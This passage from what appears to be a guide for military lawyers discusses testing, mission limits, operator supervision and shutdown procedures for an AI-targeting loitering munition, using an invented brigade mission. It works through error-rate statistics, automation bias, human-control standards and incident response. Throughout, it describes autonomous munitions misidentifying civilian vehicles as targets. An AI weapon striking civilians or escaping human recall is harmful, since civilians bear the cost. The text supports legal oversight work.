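This testing, together with training and doctrine, is supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The earlier wording was "ensure", and Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, called the new phrase a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no tests can ensure that a weapon will work in battle, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a munition for use near a town should need more evidence than one for an empty desert.

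### What the lawyer should request

A summary that gives only the two percentages is not enough. The lawyer should ask the programme office for:

- the test conditions, including terrain, season, light, weather and the types of civilian vehicle present, and whether soldiers or the maker's engineers operated the munition;
- the number of trials, counted separately for tanks and civilian vehicles, and the number of different vehicles in them;
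- a description of every failure, with its cause if anyone found it;
- any data the testers excluded, and their reasons;
- the software version they tested;
- the results against decoys, disguises, jamming and other deception.

Excluding data can change the result considerably. Suppose testers recorded 10 errors in 1,000 passes over civilian vehicles and reported a rate of 1%. They had discarded another 50 passes in which dust covered the lens and the munition misidentified 15 vehicles. With those passes included, the rate is 25 in 1,050, or 2.4%. Leaving them out was reasonable if the engineers wanted to measure the recognition software alone. But if the roads in Area A are dusty, the commander would expect nearly five wrong strikes there instead of two.

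An Australian project kept records that a lawyer could use. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, a targeting aid that alerts operators to civilians, protected symbols, and signs of injury or surrender. Its developers can trace each neural network to its training data, the settings and measures used in training, its results on video not used in its training, and the standard it had to meet. Some of the article's writers helped build the system, and they published no error rates. The article is therefore evidence that such records are feasible, but not that the system works.

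New Pentagon rules may make some of these records easier to obtain. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. The lawyer can ask for that record by name, though it may not include the test failures.

The lawyer may also need help to interpret the material. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2016 that lawyers reviewing autonomous systems might need technical insight or even simulations, which they had not needed for conventional weapons. In the CNA checklist, Stumborg and colleagues ask for tests that represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the expected environment as far as practicable, and the lawyer could discuss with an engineer whether the tests do so.

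### How much a clean test proves

If testers show the munition 100 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, its true error rate could still be well above zero. A weapon that errs occasionally will sometimes complete 100 trials without an error by chance.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of a correct result in one trial is 1 − p. The chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict the result of another. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly look for the rate at which a clean series would occur only 5% of the time:

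(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a weapon completes n independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than one in 20 series of n trials would be completed without an error. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

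| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong strikes in Area A at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5.9 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

After 100 clean trials, the commander still cannot rule out about six wrong strikes in Area A, although the most likely number is lower. It takes 299 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Area B would be as favourable as Area A at a rate of 1 in 2,400, which would take about 7,200 clean trials to show.

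The munition in the invented mission did make mistakes, and the staff has been treating its 1% error rate as exact. Testers would report that rate whether they saw one error in 100 trials or 10 in 1,000, but the upper bound on the true rate depends on the number of trials. With 100 trials, it is about 4.7%, or nine wrong strikes in Area A. With 1,000, it is about 1.7%, or between three and four wrong strikes.

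The calculation also assumes that testers decided in advance how many trials to run. A munition with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. If the maker starts again after every failed series, it has about an even chance of getting an error-free series within 14 attempts. A lawyer who sees only that series would be badly misled, which is another reason to ask about excluded data.

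### When the calculation fails

The bounds apply only if the trials resemble the mission. If a weapon was tested on 299 vehicles without an error, but only three were tractors, the upper bound on its error rate for tractors alone would be 63%. The test would be almost useless for a farming district at harvest time. The commander needs results for each type of vehicle common in the area, as the six combine harvesters in Area A showed.

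Repeated passes over the same vehicles cause a similar problem. Suppose testers flew the munition over 30 vehicles ten times each and saw no errors. If the software always gives the same answer for the same vehicle, the 300 passes count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

A fault that affects every munition at once can make the average misleading. For example, a software fault might appear on one day in 100 and make all the munitions classify every vehicle as a tank. Over many days, they would mistake an average of 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, as in the tests. But all the mistakes would happen on days with the fault, when about 19 of the brigade's 20 munitions would strike civilian vehicles in Area A. Testers who ran all 299 trials on one day would have a 99% chance of missing the fault.

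Testers should spread the trials over different days, vehicles and munitions, and launch several munitions together, because more trials of the same sort would not solve these problems. Although the lawyer cannot design such a test, they can ask how many days it lasted.

### Whether any practical test could be enough

Some of these difficulties lead to an argument that no practical amount of testing can justify releasing an autonomous weapon:

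1. A commander may release the weapon only with good grounds to believe that wrong strikes will be rare enough.
2. If the software learned its behaviour from data, only tests can provide those grounds, because nobody can work out from the program how it will respond to every scene.
3. Test results are good evidence only for conditions similar to those in the tests.
4. A battlefield has more combinations of conditions than anyone can test, and the enemy will look for untested ones.
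5. Therefore no practical test can give the commander good grounds for release.

If ten features of a scene, such as light, weather, road surface and the load on a truck, can each take five values, there are almost 10 million combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in every combination would take about 2.9 billion trials without an error. Cools and Maathuis conclude more generally that nobody can fully assure the operational reliability of autonomous weapons, because subsystems interact unpredictably and military operations produce unexpected situations.

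The commander needs less evidence for a narrower use of the munitions. A plan for one stretch of open desert on a clear morning involves far fewer combinations of conditions than all possible battlefields would, and it endangers fewer civilians. If there were only 10 civilian vehicles in the search area, 100 clean trials in similar conditions would keep the plausible average below 0.3 wrong strikes, compared with almost six in Area A.

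Evidence other than tests can also provide grounds for judging an autonomous weapon. Engineers can calculate, for example, that a munition lacks the fuel to reach the next town, whatever its recognition software does. The law requires a reasonable judgement, not certainty, and armies already use artillery that they haven't tested in every wind and temperature.

A defender of the argument can answer that artillery follows known physics. If a shell lands where expected at 10 and 20 kilometres, engineers can calculate where it will land at 15. They cannot predict the results of recognition software in this way, because a small change in a picture can produce a completely different answer. Staff may also restrict the wrong conditions, for example by specifying clear weather and daylight without realising that the software's mistakes depend on the shape of a truck's load.

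This answer is a good reason to narrow a mission by keeping civilians out of the weapon's reach, as well as by matching the weather in the tests. If nobody is there, an unknown software flaw can do little harm. The argument therefore succeeds against a day-long search of a large populated sector, but not against a short search of ground that the staff has good reason to believe is empty. Area A is between these cases, and the commander would need far more than 100 clean trials to defend using the munition there.

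### Choosing a benchmark

An error rate of 1% is hard to judge without a comparison. The lawyer could compare the munition's error rate with that of a human crew or another weapon, or with a fixed threshold.

People also misidentify targets, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so it seems natural to compare the munition with a human crew. Comparing error rates per vehicle can mislead, however, because the two may examine different numbers of vehicles. Suppose a drone crew misidentifies 2% of the civilian vehicles it examines, twice the munition's rate. If the crew flies straight to tanks that a scout has reported, it might examine only 50 civilian vehicles and make one wrong strike on average. The munitions would examine all 200 in Area A and make two. Testers should compare whole missions, with a crew as tired and hurried as it would be in battle. They should also allow for software faults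 shared across munitions, since separate crews are less likely to make the same mistake.

Comparing the weapon with other available weapons fits the law more closely, because the duty to take feasible precautions includes the choice of weapon. The weakness of this comparison is that almost any munition seems less dangerous to civilians than an artillery barrage.

With a fixed threshold, the supplier knows what to achieve and testers know how many trials they need. It also prevents the supplier from choosing a poor competitor for comparison. But a limit on errors per vehicle does not account for the amount of traffic, which is also a weakness of CNA's question about false positives. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but the directive contains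 no thresholds.

The department could sensibly use a fixed threshold to decide which weapons to field, and leave the comparison with crews and other weapons to the brigade. For that comparison, the staff should estimate how many wrong strikes and destroyed tanks each option would produce over the whole mission. Even if the munition compares best, using it may still be unlawful, because the least harmful option available can still cause excessive harm.

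### Who still tests American weapons

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's independent check on this testing. The military services run their own tests, while the office sets standards, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. Under the directive, it also sets standards for the data that programmes collect after a weapon is fielded.

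In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The order reduced the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth argued that the office's unnecessary functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

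Reports of the size of the cut differ partly because they use different baselines. The order removed about half of the people actually working there, but cut authorised civilian posts by about three quarters, from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises the audit.

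The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route called the middle tier. Staff told the GAO that the services could use this route to avoid legally required operational tests. They also reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that might cut the link to the brigade's munitions. The GAO found that stopping a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. It also found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a confirmed case.

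When Hegseth announced wider acquisition reforms in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade can be worthwhile when troops urgently need a weapon. But if testers miss a fault in a munition's recognition software, the commander who launches the munition and the civilians in the search area bear the risk.

The office has also removed its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes critics who see this as an attempt to reduce oversight, while an official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The brigade's lawyer has a card, so the change mainly affects outside experts who might have noticed a flaw.

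Oversight of military AI is also thin. In the GAO survey of 10 AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and four said their requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, KJZZ reported. By February 2026, the office that oversees those principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

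The GAO also urged the services to involve testers early, revise test plans as a weapon develops and collect continuing feedback from users. These practices suit a munition whose software changes often. The department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which asked the Navy to adopt agreements on user feedback.

A weapon that the independent office does not oversee must still go through the tests in Directive 3000.09, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one to judge the results. The staff judge advocate should ask who ran the munition's tests and who checked them. If the maker alone did both, the lawyer can ask the Army's own testers to repeat some of the trials before the mission, starting with those against decoys and jamming.

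## Limits and human supervision set before launch

Some faults in the munition may stay hidden until it flies over Area A, even if the Army's testers repeat the trials carefully. Before launch, the commander can still limit how much harm such a fault could do. The plan can include limits on the mission, a person who can intervene after launch, and a considered judgement before release. People often call all three "human control", but they prevent different failures.

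| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the mission | A munition that strays, searches too long or keeps attacking because of an unknown fault | A wrong strike inside the limits |
| A person who can intervene | A wrong strike that the person recognises in time | Mistakes that look right on the screen, several strikes at once, and anything after the radio link fails |
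| Judgement before release | A danger the staff can foresee, such as the traffic in Area B | Changes after launch, and faults the tests did not reveal |

When the munitions dived at six combine harvesters, a limit of four strikes would have spared two. An operator with a clear picture might have recognised the first harvester and saved all six. The commander's judgement before release would have helped only if someone on the staff had known that the harvest was starting.

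### Seven limits

American forces have limited their autonomous weapons for decades. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, gives examples in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, and there were no civilian objects at that depth. The LOCAAS, a loitering weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. The Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew.

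A list of permitted target types keeps the munition from attacking anything that its sensors do not match to an entry. It does not prevent an attack on a harvester that the sensors mistake for a permitted target. The list should contain only categories that the sensors can tell apart. For example, "hostile vehicles" is useless as an entry if the munition cannot sense hostility.

Limits on area and duration should be set together because targets move. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel 10 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That is nearly twice the area LOCAAS could search. The area grows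 with the square of the time, so after 40 minutes it would be four times as large. The order should therefore set a fixed boundary around ground the staff has examined, and the munitions should not follow tanks that leave it.

How well an area limit protects civilians also depends on who chose the area and why. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants. According to a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets inside a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If his account is right, the choice of area was almost the only protection civilians had. *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Outlook India, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Operators reportedly directed a drone to a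 gas station, a small but civilian area, where its software selected an object, probably the propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians.

The simplest way for the brigade to limit engagements is to launch fewer munitions, since each can strike only once. If 20 munitions search Area A, the staff expects about 13 strikes. The other seven would keep passing over civilian vehicles after most of the tanks had gone. The brigade could instead launch four at a time and check the results before launching more. On a day when a software fault makes every vehicle look like a tank, the first four munitions would hit about four civilian vehicles instead of 19. But when munitions are launched in groups, the first explosions warn the surviving tank crews.

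No-strike locations are places, such as clinics and schools, where the munition must not attack even a correctly identified tank, and each needs a margin around it. Suppose a dive lasts 10 seconds, the warhead endangers people within 50 metres, and the munition's position may be wrong by 15 metres. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres during the dive, so the margin should be the sum of the three distances, about 150 metres. The margin fails if the enemy jams the munition's satellite navigation, so the plan also has to state what the munition does when it loses its position.

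The munition may also lose its radio link, in which case it could continue the search, wait for the link to return, or stop. If it stops, the enemy could protect the whole tank column with a jammer. Tan describes a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find and attack targets without a link. A commander who wants that ability has to accept that nobody will be able to call off a strike, and the attack must be lawful without that safeguard.

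Self-deactivation ends the danger from munitions that find no target. The munition should stop searching, disarm itself and come down where soldiers can collect it, because a live warhead left in a field can kill a farmer a week later. The lawyer should ask whether the timer that ends the flight is independent of the recognition software. If both run on the same processor, one crash could disable both target recognition and the timer.

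### A specimen order

A mission order covers one operation, but rules of engagement often apply to many. The staff should put the boundary of Area A in the order and the operator's authority to call off a strike in the rules of engagement, so that the authority still applies if the plan changes.

The lawyer can check each line of the order by asking who or what will carry it out. If the munition will, an engineer has to confirm that the setting exists, and if a person will, the order has to name that person's post. "Avoid civilian casualties" fails this test because it identifies neither a setting nor a post.

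The following example is invented. It assumes that a reconnaissance drone with its own crew is available, and that nobody has tested the munition in the dark, so the brigade has to attack by day.

**Mission order, Area A**

1. **Targets:** Attack only the two tank models on the approved target list. Do not change the list, the software version or the recognition score.
2. **Area:** Search only inside the Area A boundary. Two soldiers must compare the loaded boundary with the map before each launch.
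3. **Time:** Launch between 1000 and 1025. Each munition stops searching 12 minutes after its launch.
4. **Number:** Launch four munitions. Launch the next four only after the drone crew has reported what the first four struck and the commander has approved. Launch no more than 12 in total.
5. **No-strike locations:** Do not attack any target within 150 metres of a place on the attached list.
6. **Lost signals:** A munition that loses its radio link for 10 seconds breaks off and flies to the disposal point. A munition that loses its position disarms at once.
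7. **Deactivation:** A munition that has found no target when its time ends disarms and lands at the disposal point. The engineer platoon collects it.

**Rules of engagement**

1. The operator calls off a strike if the target may not be a tank, if civilians are close to it, or if its crew is surrendering. The operator needs nobody's permission.
2. Only the brigade commander may relax a limit in the order, after hearing the staff judge advocate or the brigade judge advocate.

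If all 12 munitions find a target, the brigade should expect to destroy about 10 tanks and strike about two civilian vehicles. The limits hardly change that ratio, because they do not improve the recognition software. They mainly protect against faults that the 1% error rate does not reflect. The commander still has to decide whether striking two civilian vehicles would be excessive, and only the operator and the drone crew may be able to reduce that number during the attack.

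### One operator and 20 munitions

Suppose the brigade keeps its original plan and launches all 20 munitions at once, with one operator and no reconnaissance drone. The operator's screen shows the word "tank", a percentage and a button that calls off the dive. The operator needs six seconds to read the alert and decide, and the command takes two seconds to reach the munition and turn it away. A dive lasts 10 seconds, so the operator has two seconds to spare.

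Dives can come in clusters because tanks travel together, even if the average is only about 13 in 40 minutes, or one every three minutes. If three munitions find the same column and dive at the same moment, the operator can check only one before the other two strike.

The operator would do little good even with more time, because the only evidence on the screen is the munition's own classification. In Area A, 84% of these alerts are correct. If the operator objects to a random quarter of them, this will spare an average of 2.7 tanks and 0.5 civilian vehicles, but the share of strikes that hit tanks will still be 84%.

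Experiments suggest that people also do badly when they have better information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

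At that rate, an operator would let through 1.3 of the two wrong strikes expected in Area A. The figure is only illustrative, because it comes from students in a laboratory, who were not trained soldiers and had no lives at stake. But the students could check the aid against reliable gauges, which the brigade's operator cannot do. The Patriot crews, who were professionals, also trusted their system too much.

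Attention also declines with time. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had observers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps. They had to report when it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second. An alarm before each dive would help the operator notice it, but not judge it. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that people cannot follow very fast operations and lose concentration in very slow ones. An operator who watches forty minutes of circling followed by three dives in two seconds faces both problems.

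The staff should not count supervision as a safeguard if any of these conditions applies:

- the operator cannot see, decide and stop the munition before it strikes;
- the operator has no evidence about the target except the munition's own report;
- more dives may begin together than the operator can check;
- the munition continues to attack after it loses its link;
- the operator needs a superior's permission to call off a strike;
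- nobody has tested whether operators reject false alerts under realistic pressure.

The original plan meets at least the first three in a bunched attack. The specimen order does better, because at most four munitions fly at once and the drone crew provides a second view. The brigade still has to rehearse it. Trainers could mix false classifications into a simulated attack, then record how many the operator rejects and how long each decision takes. The 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires the interface to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to report the system's status. If a munition's camera freezes, the interface should make that clear to the operator instead of continuing to show the last image as if it were live.

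Making the munition wait for the operator's consent, rather than dive unless the operator objects, would help more, because an overloaded operator would then miss tanks instead of causing wrong strikes. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as supervised by an operator, but Tan cites a 2023 interview in which its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The brigade could ask whether its munition has a setting that requires consent. The second picture would still be necessary, because an operator who approves every alert without looking would defeat the purpose of requiring consent.

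There is a serious argument against requiring supervision in every case. CNAS says the air-dropped CBU-105 releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each selects its own target within seconds, so approving every target in real time would take 40 operators. Such a requirement, Work argues, could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians. He is right about the CBU-105, because a person has just chosen the group of vehicles and little can change before impact. The argument is weaker for munitions that search for 40 minutes, because a tank can drive into a village in that time.

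### Human judgment and human control

American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". Tan notes that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The 2023 directive provides for the approval of weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. This supports CNAS's view that official policy does not require a human in the loop for lethal decisions against people, although Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* says that it does.

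Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition either. Devitt calls the phrase contentious because people can read both "meaningful" and "control" in many ways. A moderate reading requires people to understand the weapon and restrict its targets, area and time tightly enough to be accountable for each strike. A strict reading, which CNAS criticises, also requires that a person be able to stop the weapon at any step. The Red Cross has called for effective supervision and timely deactivation as well as limits on use.

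All of these standards would rule out the release over Area B. All could allow the specimen order for Area A if the commander reasonably found the attack lawful, though the Red Cross would object to the civilian vehicles there. The standards differ on what should happen if the enemy jams the radio link. Under the American standard, the commander may let the munitions continue if they are approved to operate without the link and the commander had enough information at launch to judge the attacks lawful. Under the strict reading of meaningful human control, the munitions must stop. The moderate reading might let them continue for a few minutes over empty desert, but probably not among 200 civilian vehicles.

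The phrases also direct attention to different moments. An American lawyer can be satisfied by a good decision before launch, whereas an advocate of strict control will want to know what the operator can do during the attack. The advantage of the American approach is that it does not require anyone to treat 10 seconds to press a button as control. Its weakness is that "appropriate" can come to mean whatever the mission allows time for, and a commander short of operators could call almost any level appropriate.

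CNAS tried to make the American standard more specific with seven principles:

1. A responsible human chain of command sets the objectives, rules and limits for every use.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon need enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
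5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised bounds.
6. This satisfies the standard of appropriate human judgment if the strike is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Supervision during the attack is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that the weapon may not be performing as expected, and must have any unintended engagement of noncombatants investigated.

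The fourth principle is the most useful for the brigade. Under it, a commander who did not know about the harvest, or did not know that the munition had not been tested on harvesters, did not have enough information. The sixth is less useful than it seems, because it makes the standard depend on whether the attack is lawful, which the lawyer has to establish anyway. It also does not specify how directly a decision at 10 o'clock must be tied to a strike 40 minutes later. The specimen order sets a time limit of 12 minutes, which is one possible answer.

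Australia took a broader approach in a 2019 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It treated control as a system running from legal rules, design and testing, through training and rules of engagement, to the use of force and the evaluation afterwards. In the brigade's mission, this system would include the weapon review, the operator's rehearsals and the specimen order, as well as the button. The approach is realistic, because people made many of the decisive mistakes in the Patriot shootdowns long before anyone fired. But when control is spread across many offices, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem. The lawyer should ask at which stage the problem with the harvesters would have been caught, and insist on the name of the person responsible for that stage.

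Governments will not settle the wording soon. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN weapons conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language, which any one country could do because the conference decides by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before the conference. A staff judge advocate in a coalition may therefore work with allies who expect an operator to be able to stop every munition, and should find out whether they do before the staff writes the order.

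### Legal advice before the attack

Faster engagements leave less time to consult a lawyer. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernisation, recalled that in Afghanistan the staff judge advocate stood with him at the map board and always had a say. He warned that a future commander may not have even 30 seconds for that discussion. Breaking Defense reports that in a 2020 exercise the Army used AI to pass targets from satellite images to artillery in "tens of seconds" instead of the usual tens of minutes. A human still approved each order. Murray asked how the Army would preserve legal advice at that speed but offered no answer.

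The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published the new version. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to Bloomberg, humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future envisages AI initiating them under human monitoring. The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

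Bloomberg reported that the document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and that an appendix describes automation as no replacement for human thinking. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter describes a possible future, so it does not contradict that statement or authorise the brigade to release anything. But if monitoring becomes the main human role, the experiments on monitoring will matter more, and the doctrine's warnings alone will not make operators more alert.

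Lawyers can give more of their advice during planning. Devitt suggests a model from medicine, the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Her "advance control directive" would record what commanders authorise an autonomous system to do in situations too fast or too slow for them to follow. Commanders would first watch the system in simulations that slow down fast decisions so that people can examine each one.

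The brigade could set these limits the day before the mission. Engineers would replay a simulated attack and pause it when a tank stops beside a house, when its crew climbs out, and when the radio link fails. The commander would decide each case with the lawyer present, and the staff would write the decisions into the order. During the attack, the operator would apply decisions that the commander had time to consider.

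Like a patient's advance medical instructions, a decision made before launch can go wrong when circumstances arise that nobody imagined. The lawyer should attach conditions to the advice. For Area A, the advice might lapse if the drone crew counts more than 200 civilian vehicles, if the engineers change the software, or if the launch is delayed past 1025. The operations officer then has to bring the plan back to the commander and the lawyer before the next launch, even if the tanks are getting away.

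## What to do when the weapon behaves unexpectedly

Suppose the brigade follows the specimen order for Area A. It launches four munitions at 1000, and seven minutes later the drone crew reports that one of them has hit a combine harvester. Nobody at headquarters knows whether this is an expected error or the start of unexpected behaviour. Three munitions are still in the air, the order allows eight more, and other brigades may be using the same software. The commander has to decide how much to stop before anyone can explain what happened.

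### Aborting, suspending and withdrawing

Aborting an engagement means calling off one strike. The operator breaks off one munition's dive, and the others go on searching. Suspending a mission means holding further launches and ordering the munitions in the air to stop attacking. Withdrawing a weapon type means forbidding every unit under an authority's command to use it until that authority lifts the ban.

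An abort forgoes at most one strike, so a doubt about the target should be enough for the operator to order one. A suspension may let the tanks escape, so it is normally the commander's decision. A withdrawal takes the weapon away from units that may depend on it, so the decision needs someone who can consider more than one mission. The brigade commander can ban the munition within the brigade, the combatant commander across the theatre, and the Army in all its units.

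A hurried radio message such as "stop the munitions" could mean any of these. The brigade should give each one its own code word and practise using it. An operator who receives an unclear order should suspend the mission, because the commander can restart a search within a minute but cannot undo a strike.

The manufacturer is not allowed to stop the weapon unilaterally. The White House's June memorandum requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system or prevent its use. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as barring companies from disabling models the military has deployed. The memorandum makes no exception for a company that discovers a dangerous fault, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

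The rule is sensible because a company with a remote switch could turn off a weapon in the middle of a battle, and so could anyone who hacked the company. But if the maker's engineers find that their software misidentifies harvesters as tanks, they can only warn the government and wait. Before launch, the lawyer should find out who would receive such a warning at night and how long it would take to reach the brigade.

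### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection or is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A vague worry does not trigger this duty, but an attacker cannot escape it by refusing to look, because Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians.

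The article does not specify who must act. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. That reading is sensible, but the brigade determines much of what is possible. An operator who had a working link but no authority to use it could do nothing about the harvester, so the specimen order lets the operator call off a strike without asking anyone.

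Sometimes nobody can recall the munition. Failing to stop a diving munition that has lost its link does not breach Article 57(2)(b), because the law does not require the impossible. The commander must still cancel whatever can be cancelled, including munitions on their launchers and any in the air that still respond. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two. The brigade's original plan would keep munitions searching for 40 minutes, so the staff might know about a danger for half an hour without being able to remove it. The attack must therefore be lawful at launch without relying on later cancellation.

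The specimen order avoids part of this problem. Its munitions break off when they lose the radio link, so the operator can stop all of them by switching off the brigade's own transmitter. This works even if the stop command has a bug. It would not work under a plan that lets munitions continue without a link.

### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is intended to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Deactivating a weapon helps limit the consequences. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required an interface with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", and the 2023 edition keeps that requirement. The 2023 edition also requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles, according to the Department of War's summary.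 Those principles require that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving AI system.

None of this guarantees that an operator can recall a munition in flight. A "procedure to deactivate" could be a switch the crew uses on the ground. The lawyer should ask the engineers which functions an operator can turn off, and up to what point in the flight.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Endorsing states agree that they should have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond to them, for example by deactivating a system. The declaration is not legally binding, and deactivation is only an example of a safeguard, so a state could endorse it and still field a munition that nobody can recall.

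The White House memorandum has a more useful definition. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action as needed. A munition that could always be switched off would not meet this definition if nobody could see what it had hit.

### An incident in order

The table lists the steps to take after a suspected wrong strike. In practice, some of them overlap. For example, the signals staff should start saving data while the medics are still on their way.

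| Step | Who acts | On what authority | What to settle before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The drone crew and the operator | The mission order | Who checks each strike, and what they report |
| Stop | The operator for one strike, the commander for the mission | The rules of engagement and the commander's authority | Code words, a stopping trigger, and a deputy who can suspend |
| Protect people | The nearest troops and medics | The law of armed conflict and the commander's orders | Who can reach the area, and whom to warn if nobody can |
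| Preserve data | The operator, the signals staff and the contractor | The commander's order and the contract | Where each log is, and when the system overwrites it |
| Report | Anyone who learns of the incident, then the commander | Directive 2311.01 | Who receives the report |
| Investigate | An officer from outside the mission, with an engineer | Army Regulation 15-6, or criminal investigators' own powers | Which independent engineer can read the logs |
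| Correct | The programme office and the maker's engineers | The contract and the Army's software controls | Who approves an urgent fix |
| Review again | Weapon-review attorneys and, if necessary, the senior officials | Army Regulation 27-53 and Directive 3000.09 | Which changes require a new review |
| Return to use | Whoever stopped the weapon, or a superior | The same authority that stopped it | What evidence would be enough |

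### What six minutes cost

Nobody can stop a weapon until someone notices the problem. If the brigade had released all 20 munitions over Area B, against advice, a drone crew would have needed three minutes to reach a burning vehicle and recognise it as a delivery van. The operations officer would have needed two minutes to find the commander, who would have needed another minute to decide and have the order sent to the munitions.

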